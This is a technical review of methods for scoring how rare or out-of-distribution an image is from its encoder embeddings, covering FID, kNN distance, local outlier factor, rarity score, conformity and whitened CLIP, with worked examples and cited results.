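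The problem also arises without deliberate manipulation. Projected FastGAN, a generator that uses an ImageNet classifier during training, reached about the same FID on faces as StyleGAN2 but produced more distorted faces. The Fréchet distance with CLIP embeddings correctly ranked StyleGAN2 as better. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for following a single training run and detecting outright failures, but they caution about using it to compare generators with different designs or training methods.

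### How well the encoders agree with people

Stein and colleagues paid more than 1,000 participants to look at images one at a time and say whether each was real or generated. The participants gave 207,000 answers. The researchers used the share of wrong answers to measure how realistic each generator's images were.

The Fréchet distance computed with Inception (FID) did not correlate strongly with these judgements on any of the three high-resolution collections, though it did on CIFAR-10, where the images are tiny. People found images from diffusion models the most realistic on three of the four collections, but FID often ranked generative adversarial networks higher. Distances computed with CLIP ViT-L/14, DINOv2 and MAE matched people's judgements much better, and Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2.

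Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suggested SwAV and CLIP as alternatives to Inception, and they used the smaller CLIP ViT-B/32. Stein and colleagues later found that both SwAV and this smaller CLIP agreed poorly with people's judgments. Evaluators should therefore check which version of CLIP a study used.

However, a rare image can still be realistic, such as a photograph of an uncommon statue. Stein and colleagues examined real images, each judged by an average of 13 people, and found that participants did not tend to mistake rare images for fakes. The evidence for recommending DINOv2 therefore concerns badly generated images, and does not establish whether it is also the best encoder for finding rare images.

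### Different encoders find different images rare

Han and colleagues compared encoders on rarity itself. They applied their score to faces generated by StyleGAN2, with real portraits as the reference set, and changed only the encoder:

- With VGG16, another ImageNet classifier, many of the rarest faces had colourful face paint.
- With DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, the rarest faces looked in various directions, while the most ordinary mostly faced the camera.
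- With CLIP, babies were among the most ordinary faces. The other two encoders put formal portraits of adults there.

Han and colleagues suggest that babies' faces lie close together in CLIP's space because they are less distinctive than adults' faces. If so, a fairly small group can look common, because density depends both on how many similar images the reference set contains and on whether the encoder places them close together.

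This comparison uses small selections of the highest- and lowest-scoring faces, so it doesn't measure how far the three complete rankings overlap. It does show that which faces count as the rarest in a collection depends on the encoder. Evaluators have reason to try DINO for finding unusual poses and VGG16 for finding unusual decoration.

### What CLIP misses

Fine detail has relatively little influence on CLIP embeddings. Stein and colleagues presume this is because CLIP's training captions name the main objects but seldom describe texture. They also found in quantitative tests that CLIP's space was more organised around objects than those of most other encoders. A generated portrait with normal features but strange skin might therefore pass as ordinary.

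CLIP embeddings do contain some information about image quality, though. In *Whitened CLIP as a Likelihood Surrogate of Images and Captions*, Betser, Levi and Gilboa (2025) scored ImageNet photographs under many kinds of corruption, including noise and blur. Every kind made the images score as clearly more unusual than clean photographs. They whitened the embeddings first, which increases the weight of directions that normally vary little, and this may have helped to reveal the damage. A score that compares unwhitened embeddings may give little weight to image quality.

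Counting is another weakness. Radford and colleagues reported that CLIP struggled to count the objects in an image and to tell apart models of car, variants of aircraft and species of flower. They were using CLIP to match images with written descriptions, so the text encoder could be at fault as well as the image encoder. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a hand with six fingers or a table with nine chairs will have an unusual embedding.

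Evidence on rare concepts also comes from matching images with text. *MV-RAG* (Dayani, Benishu and Benaim, 2025) reports that CLIP is poor at measuring how well generated views of a rare object match its name. The paper compares real photographs of four objects with each object's full name and with the name of its general class. The figures are average similarities on the paper's scale.

| Object in the photographs | Similarity to full name | Similarity to "dog" or "car" |
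|---|---|---|
| Bucovina Shepherd Dog (rare) | 63.59 | 63.41 |
| BMW 319 (rare) | 66.33 | 65.14 |
| Airedale Terrier (common) | 89.54 | 64.23 |
| American Hairless Terrier (common) | 83.08 | 64.59 |

The full name raised the similarity by 18 to 25 points for the common breeds but by only about one point or less for the rare objects, as if their extra words carried almost no meaning.

Four objects are a small sample, but Dayani and colleagues also ran a larger test. They mixed images of 196 mostly rare concepts with the MS-COCO collection and searched for each concept by its description. On average, 54% of the top five results were correct when CLIP compared the description with the images, and 79% with SigLIP. BM25, which only matches words in the description with words in the images' captions, reached 85%. It needs captions that contain the right words, so it wouldn't work on images without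 captions.

These failures affect an image-only rarity score less directly. Dayani and colleagues switched to comparing images with images, using CLIP and DINOv2, because they considered this more reliable for rare objects. But the failures can still affect an evaluator who builds her reference set by typing names into a CLIP search, since a search for Bucovina shepherds may return images of other dogs.

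### How the reference set changes the score

Even a modest change of reference set can change how inputs rank. Betser and colleagues scored the images in MS-COCO against MS-COCO itself and then against Flickr8k, another collection of captioned everyday photographs. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.69 for these images and 0.77 for the images in Flickr8k. Scores for captions were more stable, with correlations of 0.74 for MS-COCO and 0.88 for Flickr8k.

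Betser and colleagues conclude that their method generalises well between datasets of the same kind, but their figures give weaker support for using it to judge individual images. If the figures are ordinary linear correlations, one set of image scores accounts for only 48% to 59% of the variation in the other, and an image near the top of one ranking could be much lower in the other. Some of the disagreement may arise because one score in each comparison measured a collection against itself, and some because the reference sets were limited in size. Two independent reference sets might agree somewhat better.

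The effect is likely to be larger when the reference set comes from a different domain. Betser and colleagues used MS-COCO photographs as the reference and found that artistic versions of ImageNet objects scored as more unusual than photographs. Of these, graffiti were closest to photographs and video-game images were furthest from them. An evaluator who used video-game images as the reference would probably get roughly the reverse order.

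An evaluator who wants to know which of two collections contains more unusual images should score both against the same reference set, rather than each against itself. Han and colleagues did this by merging CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, with FFHQ, whose portraits of the general public vary more in age, ethnicity and background. FFHQ had more images with high rarity scores. Using the same method, they found that an unfiltered collection of cat pictures was more varied than one consisting only of close-ups of cats' faces.

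### Rare in the reference set or rare in the encoder's training data

The encoder's training data can affect a score even though the formula doesn't include it. The photograph of a tractor scored against faces is an easy case because CLIP has probably learned to tell tractors from faces.

Rarity is harder to judge for portraits scored with Inception, because faces had no class of their own in the encoder's training. Even if the reference set is full of faces, the score will depend heavily on clothes and accessories, so an unusual hat may make a portrait count as rare when an unusual face would not.

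The most misleading case is an input that is rare in both the reference set and the encoder's training data. Suppose the reference set contains ordinary dogs and the new photograph shows a Bucovina shepherd. If CLIP has learned little about the breed, the photograph's embedding may fall among those of other dogs and get a low rarity score. Dayani and colleagues didn't test this with an image-only score, so it is a risk to check for and hasn't been established as a failure. A low rarity score can mean that the reference set contains many similar images, or that the encoder can't distinguish the new image from the reference images.

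Dayani and colleagues call their rare concepts "out-of-distribution" because they chose names far from anything in their generator's training data. The Bucovina shepherd breed would still be in-distribution relative to a reference set of Bucovina shepherds.

### Resizing and compression

Most encoders expect images of a fixed size, so a program usually has to shrink a photograph before embedding it, and the shrinking method affects the result. For example, if an image has alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, averaging neighbouring columns gives an even grey, but keeping every second column gives solid black or solid white. In signal processing, such false patterns are called aliasing.

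Borji (2021), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, describes a study by Gaurav Parmar and colleagues that found aliasing in the resizing functions of common deep-learning libraries. Inconsistent resizing could produce very different FID values. Parmar and colleagues released Clean-FID, a program that computes FID with one standard procedure.

The same mistake can distort a score for single inputs. If an evaluator resizes her reference photographs with one library and her new images with another, all the new images may shift in the same direction and look unusual. Compression can have a similar effect. JPEG discards fine detail and can leave faint square blocks, so comparing JPEG photographs with generated PNG images partly measures the difference between file formats.

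She should therefore start from the original files and process every image with the same program and settings. If the reference images exist only as JPEGs, she can compress the new images to a similar quality, which reduces the mismatch but may not remove it. She should also record the exact version of the encoder. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues note that FID values change with the copy of the Inception network used, and values from different encoders aren't comparable.

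### Checks before scoring

A few hundred images with known properties can reveal most of these problems before the evaluator scores anything that matters:

1. **Ordinary images.** She sets aside some images from the same source as the reference set and removes any near-copies of reference images. Their scores show what is normal for an image that the reference set doesn't contain.
2. **Rare images.** She picks, by eye, valid examples of the kind of rarity that she wants to detect, and computes the AUROC against the ordinary images. If it is near 0.5, the encoder may not register the difference, and she should try another one before adjusting the formula.
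3. **Corrupted images.** She damages copies of the ordinary images at several strengths. The scores should rise with the damage, but they don't always. Although every corruption raised the scores of Betser and colleagues, stronger motion blur or glass blur did not consistently raise them further.
4. **Reprocessed images.** She resizes the ordinary images with another library and saves them at another JPEG quality. This should change their scores far less than the gap between ordinary and rare images.
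5. **A second reference set.** She repeats the scoring with another collection of the same kind. Images that look rare against only one of the two need a closer look.

Rare images and corrupted images may both score high. If so, the score can pick out images for inspection, but someone still has to look at them to tell a white tiger from a badly overexposed photo of an ordinary one.

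## Scoring one input by its nearest neighbours

Once the evaluator has an encoder and a reference set, she can score a new image by how far its embedding lies from the closest reference embeddings. Lee, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Rare Sample Generation with Pretrained GANs*, credit this distance to a 1965 paper by Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, thought that research on OOD detection had largely overlooked it, and tested this procedure:

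1. Embed every reference image once, divide each embedding by its length, and store the results.
2. Embed the new image and divide its embedding by its length too.
3. Compute the distance from the new embedding to every stored one.
4. Sort the distances and take the k-th smallest as the score.

This score is the kNN distance. Some studies average the k smallest distances instead, and use the same name or "average kNN".

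Dividing each embedding by its length leaves only its direction, which is also all that CLIP's training compares. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the nearest neighbours by distance are also the most similar by cosine. Sun and colleagues found that distances between an ordinary classifier's features did not work well without this step. They also note that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of stored images.

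A new input's kNN distance, say 0.5, means little on its own, so *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes each reference item's kNN distance to the other reference items for comparison.

### Two scores that allow for local spacing

Some regions of a reference set are naturally sparser than others. The local outlier factor (LOF), which Markus Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. Let r(o) be the distance from a reference point o to its own k-th nearest neighbour. Then:

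- reach(x, o) is the distance from x to o, or r(o) if that is larger.
- density(x) is 1 divided by the average of reach(x, o) over the k nearest neighbours of x.
- LOF(x) is the average density of those neighbours, divided by density(x).

Using r(o) as a minimum prevents an input that almost coincides with a reference point from getting an enormous density. A score near 1 means that the input's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours'. *Goodness of Fit for Bayesian Generative Models with Applications in Population Genetics* (2025) explains that a score of about 3 means the density around the input is about a third of the neighbourhood average.

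Han and colleagues compute the rarity score by drawing a ball of radius r(o) around every reference point o. The score of a new input is the radius of the smallest ball that contains it. If no ball contains it, the score is undefined.

### A worked example

Five reference points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10 and 14, and k = 1. The points at 0, 1 and 2 each have their nearest neighbour at distance 1, so their balls have radius 1. The points at 10 and 14 are each other's nearest neighbours, 4 apart, so their balls have radius 4. The balls cover the line from −1 to 3 and from 6 to 18.

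| Input | kNN distance | LOF | Rarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | undefined |
| 100 | 86 | 21.5 | undefined |

Input 1.5 lies in the balls around 1 and 2, so its rarity is 1. Input 12 lies in the balls around 10 and 14, so its rarity is 4. Input 5 lies in the gap between 3 and 6, which no ball covers, so it has no rarity score.

By kNN distance, 5 is somewhat more unusual than 12. The LOF separates them more sharply. The closest reference point to 5 is 2, whose own nearest neighbour is only 1 away, so 5 is three times as isolated as 2. Input 12 has the same LOF as 1.5 because wide spacing is normal around 10 and 14. Input 5 has no rarity score because it is further from every reference point than that point's own nearest neighbour is. An input at 17.5 has a rarity score of 4 because it lies inside the ball around 14, even though it is 3.5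 away from its nearest reference point, further than 5 is from 2.

LOF is a poor choice for finding semantic rarity. With a reference set of thousands of passport photographs and a few scattered party snapshots, a new party snapshot can have an LOF close to 1, even though its kNN distance and rarity score would both be high.

An undefined score is useful when the evaluator is searching a generator's output for rare but valid images. If she sorted the output by kNN distance, badly broken images could rank highest because they lie far from everything. The rarity score is undefined for many of these images. But for OOD detection, she most wants to find the inputs without a score, and the rarity score doesn't distinguish 5 from 100. For both purposes, she can list the unscored inputs separately and sort that list by kNN distance.

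### Why the distance ranks inputs by density

Suppose the n reference embeddings are independent draws from a density p in d dimensions. A ball of radius r has volume V · r^d, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. If the ball around x is small enough that the density is nearly constant inside it, each draw lands there with probability about p(x) · V · r^d, so on average about n · p(x) · V · r^d reference embeddings fall inside.

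The kNN distance is the radius at which the ball first contains k of them. Setting the expected number equal to k and solving for the density gives

p(x) ≈ k / (n · V · r^d).

Only r, the kNN distance, differs between inputs, and a larger r always gives a lower density, so sorting inputs from the smallest kNN distance to the largest sorts them from the highest estimated density to the lowest. In the example, d is 1 and V is 2 (the length of the interval from −1 to 1), so the estimates are 0.2 for input 1.5, 0.05 for 12 and 0.033 for 5. Sorting by the average distance to the k nearest neighbours usually gives a similar order, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

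The same formula turns the radius of a reference ball into a density estimate at the ball's centre, and the smallest radius gives the highest estimate. The rarity score therefore ranks an image by the densest reference point whose ball contains it.

The ranking of inputs by estimated density is much more reliable than the estimates themselves. With 768 dimensions, increasing r by 1% divides the estimate by about 2,000. The appropriate d is also unclear, because embeddings of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere and may vary in far fewer than 768 directions. A wrong d doesn't change the ranking as long as the same d applies everywhere. The density also depends on the encoder's coordinates, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density scores applies here too.

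The estimate has the advantage of not assuming any particular shape for the cloud of embeddings. Sun and colleagues compared it with the Mahalanobis distance on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, using five collections of OOD images. The average FPR95 was 29% for the kNN distance and 38% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five collections, including house numbers, but it wrongly accepted 84% of the images in a collection of scenes, compared with 48% for the kNN distance.

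### What the rarity score finds

Han and colleagues first sorted real images by nearest-neighbour distance. In each collection, the images with the smallest distances looked typical and those with the largest looked highly individual. They then scored 10,000 generated images against 30,000 real ones, with k = 3 and embeddings from VGG16, and looked at both ends of the ranking. The highest-scoring faces had fancy hats or the face paint mentioned earlier. Two other collections gave these results:

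- Among wild animals, typical tigers scored lowest, and most of the highest-scoring images showed lionesses with light-coloured fur.
- Among artworks, oil portraits scored lowest, and statues and flat paintings scored highest.

The pattern was less clear in the LSUN collections, which include uncurated pictures of cats, cars and horses. Han and colleagues attribute this to the many poor images in the training data. Their evidence here is a visual check of a handful of images from each end of the ranking, which doesn't show how well the score orders the thousands in between.

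Another experiment gives some support for the middle of the range. StyleGAN2 has a truncation setting that pulls its faces towards an average face; higher values pull less and let the faces vary more. When Han and colleagues raised this setting from 0.2 to 1.0, the whole distribution of rarity scores shifted upwards. At 0.2 and below, the scores clustered on a few values, because many near-identical faces fell into the same ball and were scored by the same radius. An evaluator who sees many exactly equal scores should check for repeated images.

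### Images outside every ball

Han and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the generated images in their test fell outside every ball when k was 3 or more. They exclude these images because their quality isn't guaranteed, and they show one with visible defects.

Lee and colleagues object that images without a score can be high-quality and free of defects. They attribute this to regions where real images belong but which the balls don't cover. They also list defects among the features of the rarest images that did get a score. An evaluator of generated faces should therefore look at samples without a score as well as samples with a high one.

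The average rarity score leaves out unscored images, so its meaning also depends on how many there are. Lee and colleagues tested Polarity sampling, which makes a generator favour sparse regions of its output. It raised the mean rarity score of StyleGAN2's faces from 18.88 to as much as 24.83. But the share of faces inside the balls fell from 69% to 38%, so the higher average covers only a minority of the output.

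Perini, Rudolph and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Evaluation of Auxiliary Anomalies with the Expected Anomaly Posterior*, give inputs outside the balls a score of 0 instead of leaving them undefined. This is risky in a program that sorts by rarity, since the strangest inputs end up beside the most ordinary ones. It suited their purpose, though, because they wanted realistic anomalies at the top and everything else below. For each of 18 image collections, mostly photographs of manufactured products, they mixed three equal groups:

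- real defects
- normal images wrongly labelled as defects
- examples from unrelated datasets

The rarity score, computed on SigLIP embeddings with k = 10, ranked the real defects above the other two groups with an average AUROC of 0.681, compared with 0.491 for random scores. The unrelated examples could come from tables of numbers that the researchers had projected to the right length, so this was probably an easier test than separating rare photographs from subtly broken ones.

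In one collection, of floor tiles, the real defects looked so unlike normal tiles that they fell outside the balls. Perini and colleagues' method, which combines the rarity score with an anomaly detector, therefore treated them as unrealistic and did worse than chance.

### Choosing k

In the worked example, raising k from 1 to 2 gives the point at 10 a ball of radius 8, since its second-nearest neighbour is at 2. That ball contains 5 and 12, so both now have a rarity of 8. With k = 4, the ball around 10 has a radius of 10 and also contains 1.5. It is the smallest of the five balls, so all three inputs have a rarity of 10.

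Perini and colleagues say that the score "strongly depends" on k. If k is too low, valid images that differ slightly from the reference set get no score. If k is too high, unrealistic inputs fall inside the balls and are scored as if they were valid.

Han and colleagues call their score robust to the choice of k. They tried every k from 1 to 10 and compared the resulting rankings. For images that already had a score at k = 3, the average rank correlation with the other rankings stayed at 0.8 or above for every k from 3 to 10. But the correlation changed a lot for images that entered the balls around reference images only at a larger k. So the order of images well inside the reference set is fairly stable, but which images get a score at all depends on k.

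Perini and colleagues propose setting k from a small number m of known anomalies:

1. For each known anomaly, find the smallest k at which some ball contains it.
2. Rescale this value to between 0 and 1 by computing (k − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of reference points.
3. Add up the rescaled values to get S, and form the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + m − S). This is the result of starting from a uniform distribution and treating the rescaled values as evidence.
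4. Take the 95th percentile of this distribution and convert it back to a k.

They state that at least 95% of real anomalies will then get a score. The arithmetic doesn't support this in general. The Beta distribution describes the average rescaled value, so with many known anomalies the result settles near that average, and anomalies that need a much larger k stay outside the balls and get no score. With few known anomalies, the uniform starting point dominates, so if n is 1,000 and all ten known anomalies are already inside the balls at k = 1, the rule still chooses a k of about 239. With a hundred such anomalies it would choose about 30. The published results don't show how well the rule works by itself, because the method that uses it also includes the anomaly detector.

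A simpler version is to sort the values from the first step and choose the smallest k that covers 95% of them. The evaluator already has suitable examples if she picked out rare images to test her encoder. She should use half of them to choose k and the other half to check how many get a score. She also needs some broken or foreign images to check that the balls aren't large enough to contain those too.

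For the plain kNN distance, Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k from 1 to 5,000 on validation data and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. *Goodness of Fit for Bayesian Generative Models with Applications in Population Genetics* describes earlier work that set k to a fixed share of the reference set, typically 1%. Han and colleagues used a k of 3, which is 0.01% of their 30,000 images. A small k makes sense for the rarity score because the balls grow with k, and once they are too large, the score no longer excludes anything. The kNN distance doesn't have this problem, so it can use a larger k.

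The choice of k also determines how large a group must be to count as common. Suppose a reference set of 30,000 animal photographs includes twenty very similar pictures of white tigers. With k = 3, a new white tiger picture has three close neighbours and looks ordinary. With k = 50, at least thirty of its fifty nearest neighbours must show something else, so its distance is larger. Duplicate files in the reference set cause the same problem on a smaller scale. With k = 1, an image with an exact copy gets a ball of radius zero.

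*LeCellModel* (2026) reports a severe case of this problem with gene-expression data. One test involved finding the 1% of immune cells that had been exposed to a signalling protein. A distance-based score in the model's own embedding space had an AUROC of 0.27, far worse than chance, because the exposed cells were packed closely together. But for the same protein and cell type, the kNN score reached 0.863 when the embedding came from principal component analysis, a simple linear method.

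### Uses in 2025 and 2026

*Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) uses nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space to check whether an image generator has memorised its training data. For each generated image, it finds the highest cosine similarity to any of the 1.28 million ImageNet training images. The average was 0.850, compared with 0.890 for real photographs that the generator had not seen. The paper concludes that the generator isn't memorising. The figures are evidence against widespread copying, but an average can hide a small number of copied images. Either originality or defects in the generated images could explain the lower similarity.

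d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, tried using the average kNN distance to make generated faces more varied. Their reference set was 10,000 real images embedded with SigLIP 2, a successor to SigLIP. At each step of the generation, the program nudged the unfinished image in the direction that increased its distance from its nearest neighbours. The researchers varied the strength of this nudge while a separate term controlled how many faces had eyeglasses:

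| Strength | Effective number of distinct images | Share of images inside the balls of real images | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.47 | 81.4% | 19.21 |
| 5 | 6.58 | 80.5% | 19.39 |
| 20 | 6.88 | 77.8% | 20.77 |
| 40 | 7.31 | 76.5% | 23.80 |

Each row comes from a single run of 2,000 images, so the small differences may be noise, but the same trade-off appeared when they controlled gender instead of eyeglasses. The kNN distance keeps increasing as an image moves away from the real data, so maximising it can push a generator past rare but valid faces to invalid ones. Lee and colleagues avoided this in their own generator by accepting only images inside the balls around real images.

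Outside CLIP's space, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) applied the LOF with 20 neighbours to embeddings of people's written opinions to find minority views within each group. Most of the language models it tested wrote summaries that represented these opinions less well than majority ones. Randomly chosen opinions showed almost no gap, so the LOF had picked out opinions that the models handled differently. *Boost-and-Skip* (2025), which aims to generate rare images, reports the average kNN distance, the LOF and the rarity score on four benchmarks, and its method did well on all three measures.

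Density in an embedding space can also be measured without neighbours. For images and prompts from AI art competitions, *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (2026) defines novelty as the inverse of the probability that a normalizing flow assigns to an OpenCLIP embedding. It trained the flow on half of the competitions and scored the other half. The paper cautions that an image that is novel by this measure is unusual for the collection, but not necessarily good or meaningful.

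## Scoring one input by a distribution fitted to CLIP embeddings

A nearest-neighbour score compares an image only with other images. CLIP can also compare an image with text, and their similarity estimates how much more often the two occur together than they would if they were independent. It doesn't estimate how probable the image is, so an image's similarities with captions don't show whether it is common or rare. To judge that, the evaluator still needs a reference set, but she can summarise its embeddings with a fitted probability distribution instead of storing and searching all of them.

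### What CLIP similarity estimates

Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, give the relationship as

p(t | i) / p(t) = exp(a · s(i, t)) / Z(i).

Here s(i, t) is the cosine similarity between image i and text t, a is a scaling factor close to 100, and Z(i) is the average of exp(a · s) over all texts. The left-hand side is the probability of the text given the image, divided by the text's overall probability. This equals the joint probability of image and text divided by the product of their separate probabilities.

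The ratio comes from the training task. SigLIP, for example, learns to tell an image's own caption from the captions of other images. If there are ν random captions for each true one, caption t is the true caption of image i with probability p(t | i) / (p(t | i) + ν · p(t)). Dividing the top and bottom by p(t) leaves only ν and the ratio p(t | i) / p(t), so the task requires no information about how common the image is.

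Suppose one caption in a hundred mentions a dog, and half the captions of dog photographs do. The ratio for a dog photograph and the word "dog" is 0.5/0.01, or 50. If one caption in a million mentions a white tiger, and half the captions of white tiger photographs do, the ratio is 500,000. If Z is the same for both images, the rarer one's similarity should be higher by about 0.09. Averaging over many captions doesn't help. If each caption is weighted by its probability p(t), the average ratio is 1 for every image, because the probabilities p(t | i) add up to 1.

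A trained model only approximates these ratios. Uchiyama and colleagues acknowledge that treating CLIP's ratios as those of its training data is a strong assumption. The error may be large for rare concepts, since Dayani and colleagues' rare dog was much less similar to its own name than the common breeds were to theirs.

The ratios can measure how distinctive an input is. Uchiyama and colleagues used them to estimate the KL divergence between the probabilities of captions before and after seeing an image, and did the same for images before and after reading a caption. Among the photographs in MS-COCO, those with the lowest values were typically sports scenes, and those with the highest had more varied content. The lowest-scoring captions were sentences such as "There is no image here to provide a caption for", which don't describe any picture. With n sample images, the estimate can't exceed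 the natural logarithm of n. The twelve highest-scoring captions all have the value 8.5172, which is the logarithm of 5,000, so the score can't rank them against each other.

### Matching an image against class names

Some OOD detectors use the similarities by listing the classes that the evaluator considers ordinary. In their survey of CLIP-based detection, Li and colleagues describe the usual starting point. The program turns each class name into a caption such as "a photo of a dog" and computes

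p(class k | image) = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ),

where s_k is the image's similarity to the k-th caption and τ controls how strongly the largest similarity dominates. Z drops out because it is the same for every class.

Maximum concept matching (MCM) takes the largest of these probabilities as its score. A dog photograph matches "dog" much better than "cat" or "airplane". A teapot photograph matches none of them well, so its probabilities are usually more equal, and the low maximum marks it as OOD. But the probabilities always add up to 1, so an OOD image can still get a high maximum if it is clearly closer to one name than to the rest, as a wolf photograph is to "dog".

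NegLabel adds a large set of words, chosen from a text database because they are far from the known class names. Its score depends on how the probability is split between the known names and the added words, one of which may fit the teapot. EOE instead generates categories likely to be confused with the known ones, for example by asking for three that look like a horse.

All three methods test whether an image matches a known class, not whether it is a common example of that class. A white tiger is rare, but it passes because it matches "tiger". MCM also needs several classes, because with a single class name, such as "face" for a reference set of portraits, its probability is always 1.

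### Conformity

A simple way to score a new image is to measure how close its embedding is to the average image embedding. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) defines an image's conformity as its average cosine similarity to the other images in a reference set. Low conformity means the image is unlike most of the set.

If all embeddings have length 1, an image's conformity (its average cosine similarity to the reference images) equals the dot product of its embedding with their mean embedding, so computing it doesn't require thousands of comparisons. On MS-COCO, Levi and Gilboa measured a correlation of 0.9998 between conformity and cosine similarity to the mean. Uchiyama and colleagues add that, for embeddings of length 1, the squared distance from the mean is a constant minus twice the same dot product. Sorting images from highest to lowest conformity therefore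 also sorts them from nearest to farthest from the mean.

Levi and Gilboa explain why common images might lie near the mean. A training batch may contain many surfing photographs, and the caption of one would fit several others, but the loss counts these matches as errors. An embedding near the mean has similar cosines with many captions, so it avoids the heavy penalty for a confident "error". A rare image has fewer similar images in its batch, so CLIP can place it further from the mean.

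To test this idea, Levi and Gilboa shifted all the image embeddings towards or away from the origin and recomputed the loss. The loss was lowest near the embeddings' actual position, which is off-centre. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because training had already minimised nearly the same loss, so we would expect a minimum near the trained position whatever caused the embeddings to be off-centre.

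Images and captions need separate averages. In CLIP ViT-B/32, Levi and Gilboa separated every MS-COCO image from every caption using only two of the 512 features, so a caption scored against the image average would look unusual whatever its content. The length of an embedding before normalisation is not a good substitute for conformity. The longest caption embeddings belonged to unusual sentences such as "I am not sure what this image is", but in Uchiyama and colleagues' data, longer image embeddings tended to lie closer to the mean.

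Conformity also treats all directions alike, although some CLIP features vary much more than others and many are correlated. A small displacement in a direction where embeddings vary little may be more unusual than a large one in a direction where they vary a lot.

### Whitened CLIP

The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring distance from the mean relative to the embeddings' usual spread in each direction. Suppose embeddings have only two features, which are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image 2 units from the mean along the first feature is one standard deviation away, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1. An image 2 units from the mean along the second is four standard deviations away, so its squared distance is 16.

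Whitened CLIP, the method of Betser and colleagues, computes this distance in CLIP's embedding space:

1. Embed the reference images, and compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Betser and colleagues used 5,000 photographs from MS-COCO and CLIP ViT-L/14, which gives 768 numbers per image.
2. Find the eigenvectors of Σ, which are uncorrelated directions of variation, and its eigenvalues, which are the variances along them.
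3. Subtract μ from the new embedding x. Take its coordinate along each eigenvector and divide it by the square root of the matching eigenvalue. The result is the whitened embedding y.
4. Add up the squares of the 768 numbers in y. A high total means that the image is unusual.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to multiplying x − μ by a matrix W that satisfies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. The squared norm of y is then

‖y‖² = (x − μ)ᵀWᵀW(x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ),

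and the right-hand side is the definition of the squared Mahalanobis distance. Several matrices W satisfy the condition, but they all give the same score. The score is therefore an established distance applied to CLIP, and what Betser and colleagues add is a probabilistic reading of it. If the whitened embeddings followed a standard normal distribution, the log-likelihood of an image's embedding would be

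log p(y) = −½ (768 · log 2π + ‖y‖²).

The first term is the same for every image, so ranking by log-likelihood is the same as ranking by distance.

Whitened CLIP and conformity give related but clearly different rankings. Uchiyama and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.63 between the two scores on images, so each accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the other.

### Results on shifted and defective images

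The corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C) and artistic versions (ImageNet-R) mentioned earlier had higher whitened norms than ordinary ImageNet photographs. Betser and colleagues also scored ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that image classifiers get wrong. These photographs had norms only slightly higher than ImageNet's, which is reasonable because a photograph can be hard to classify without being strange. The results are histograms without AUROCs, so they show the direction of each shift more clearly than how reliably the score would classify a single image.

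The evidence on generated images with visible defects is more limited. Betser and colleagues compared real photographs of subjects such as a hand, a dog, zebras and a surfer with a few similar generated images that had defects. All of the defective images had lower likelihoods than the real ones.

In a larger test, they used UnCLIP, which generates images from CLIP embeddings, to make ten versions of each of the 5,000 MS-COCO photographs. These versions tended to have lower likelihoods than the originals. Some of this difference may arise because the mean and covariance were fitted to the originals. The squared norms of the fitted images must average 768. If the embeddings followed a normal distribution, new images from the same source would average about 908, because the fit adapts to accidental features of the 5,000 images. The UnCLIP versions resemble the originals, so the fitting probably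 put them at a smaller disadvantage than this.

In *General and Domain-Specific Zero-shot Detection of Generated Images via Conditional Likelihood*, Betser, Hofman and colleagues later tested the score as a detector of generated images in several domains. They compared it with their own method, CLIDE, which fits a separate distribution for each new image. CLIDE finds the 500 most similar real images from the same domain, keeps the 400 directions in which they vary most, and computes the likelihood in those directions only. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing generated images from real ones.

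| Images | Whitened CLIP, fitted to MS-COCO | CLIDE |
|---|---|---|
| General | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Artistic | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Damaged cars | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Invoices | 0.18 | 0.91 |

When the distribution was fitted to MS-COCO embeddings, a generated invoice scored as more unusual than a real one in only 18% of pairs. Both kinds of invoice differ from the everyday photographs in MS-COCO, and the score measures how much they differ, which has little to do with whether they are genuine.

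CLIDE differs from the older score by using real images from the right domain and fitting them locally. For cars, the reference images seem to account for most of the gain. When Betser, Hofman and colleagues added real photographs of damaged cars to the general reference set, the results on cars stayed high even with a single distribution for all images. Someone evaluating invoices should therefore collect some genuine invoices before trying a more elaborate method.

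### Testing the Gaussian claim

Betser and colleagues support the probabilistic reading with two standard tests of normality. They divided the 5,000 whitened embeddings into 20 groups of 250, tested each feature in each group, and averaged the results. Of the 768 image features, 98.3% passed the Anderson–Darling test, which is especially sensitive to the tails, and 99.3% passed the D'Agostino–Pearson test, which checks for asymmetry and heavy or light tails. For captions, the pass rates were 90.1% and 99.2%.

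These tests examine one feature at a time, but the log-likelihood formula requires all 768 features to be jointly normal. *Shared Gaussianization* (2026) cites a theoretical result from Betser and others that, under certain assumptions, embeddings trained with CLIP's kind of loss look Gaussian along any small number of directions when there are many dimensions. This can hold even when the full distribution isn't Gaussian.

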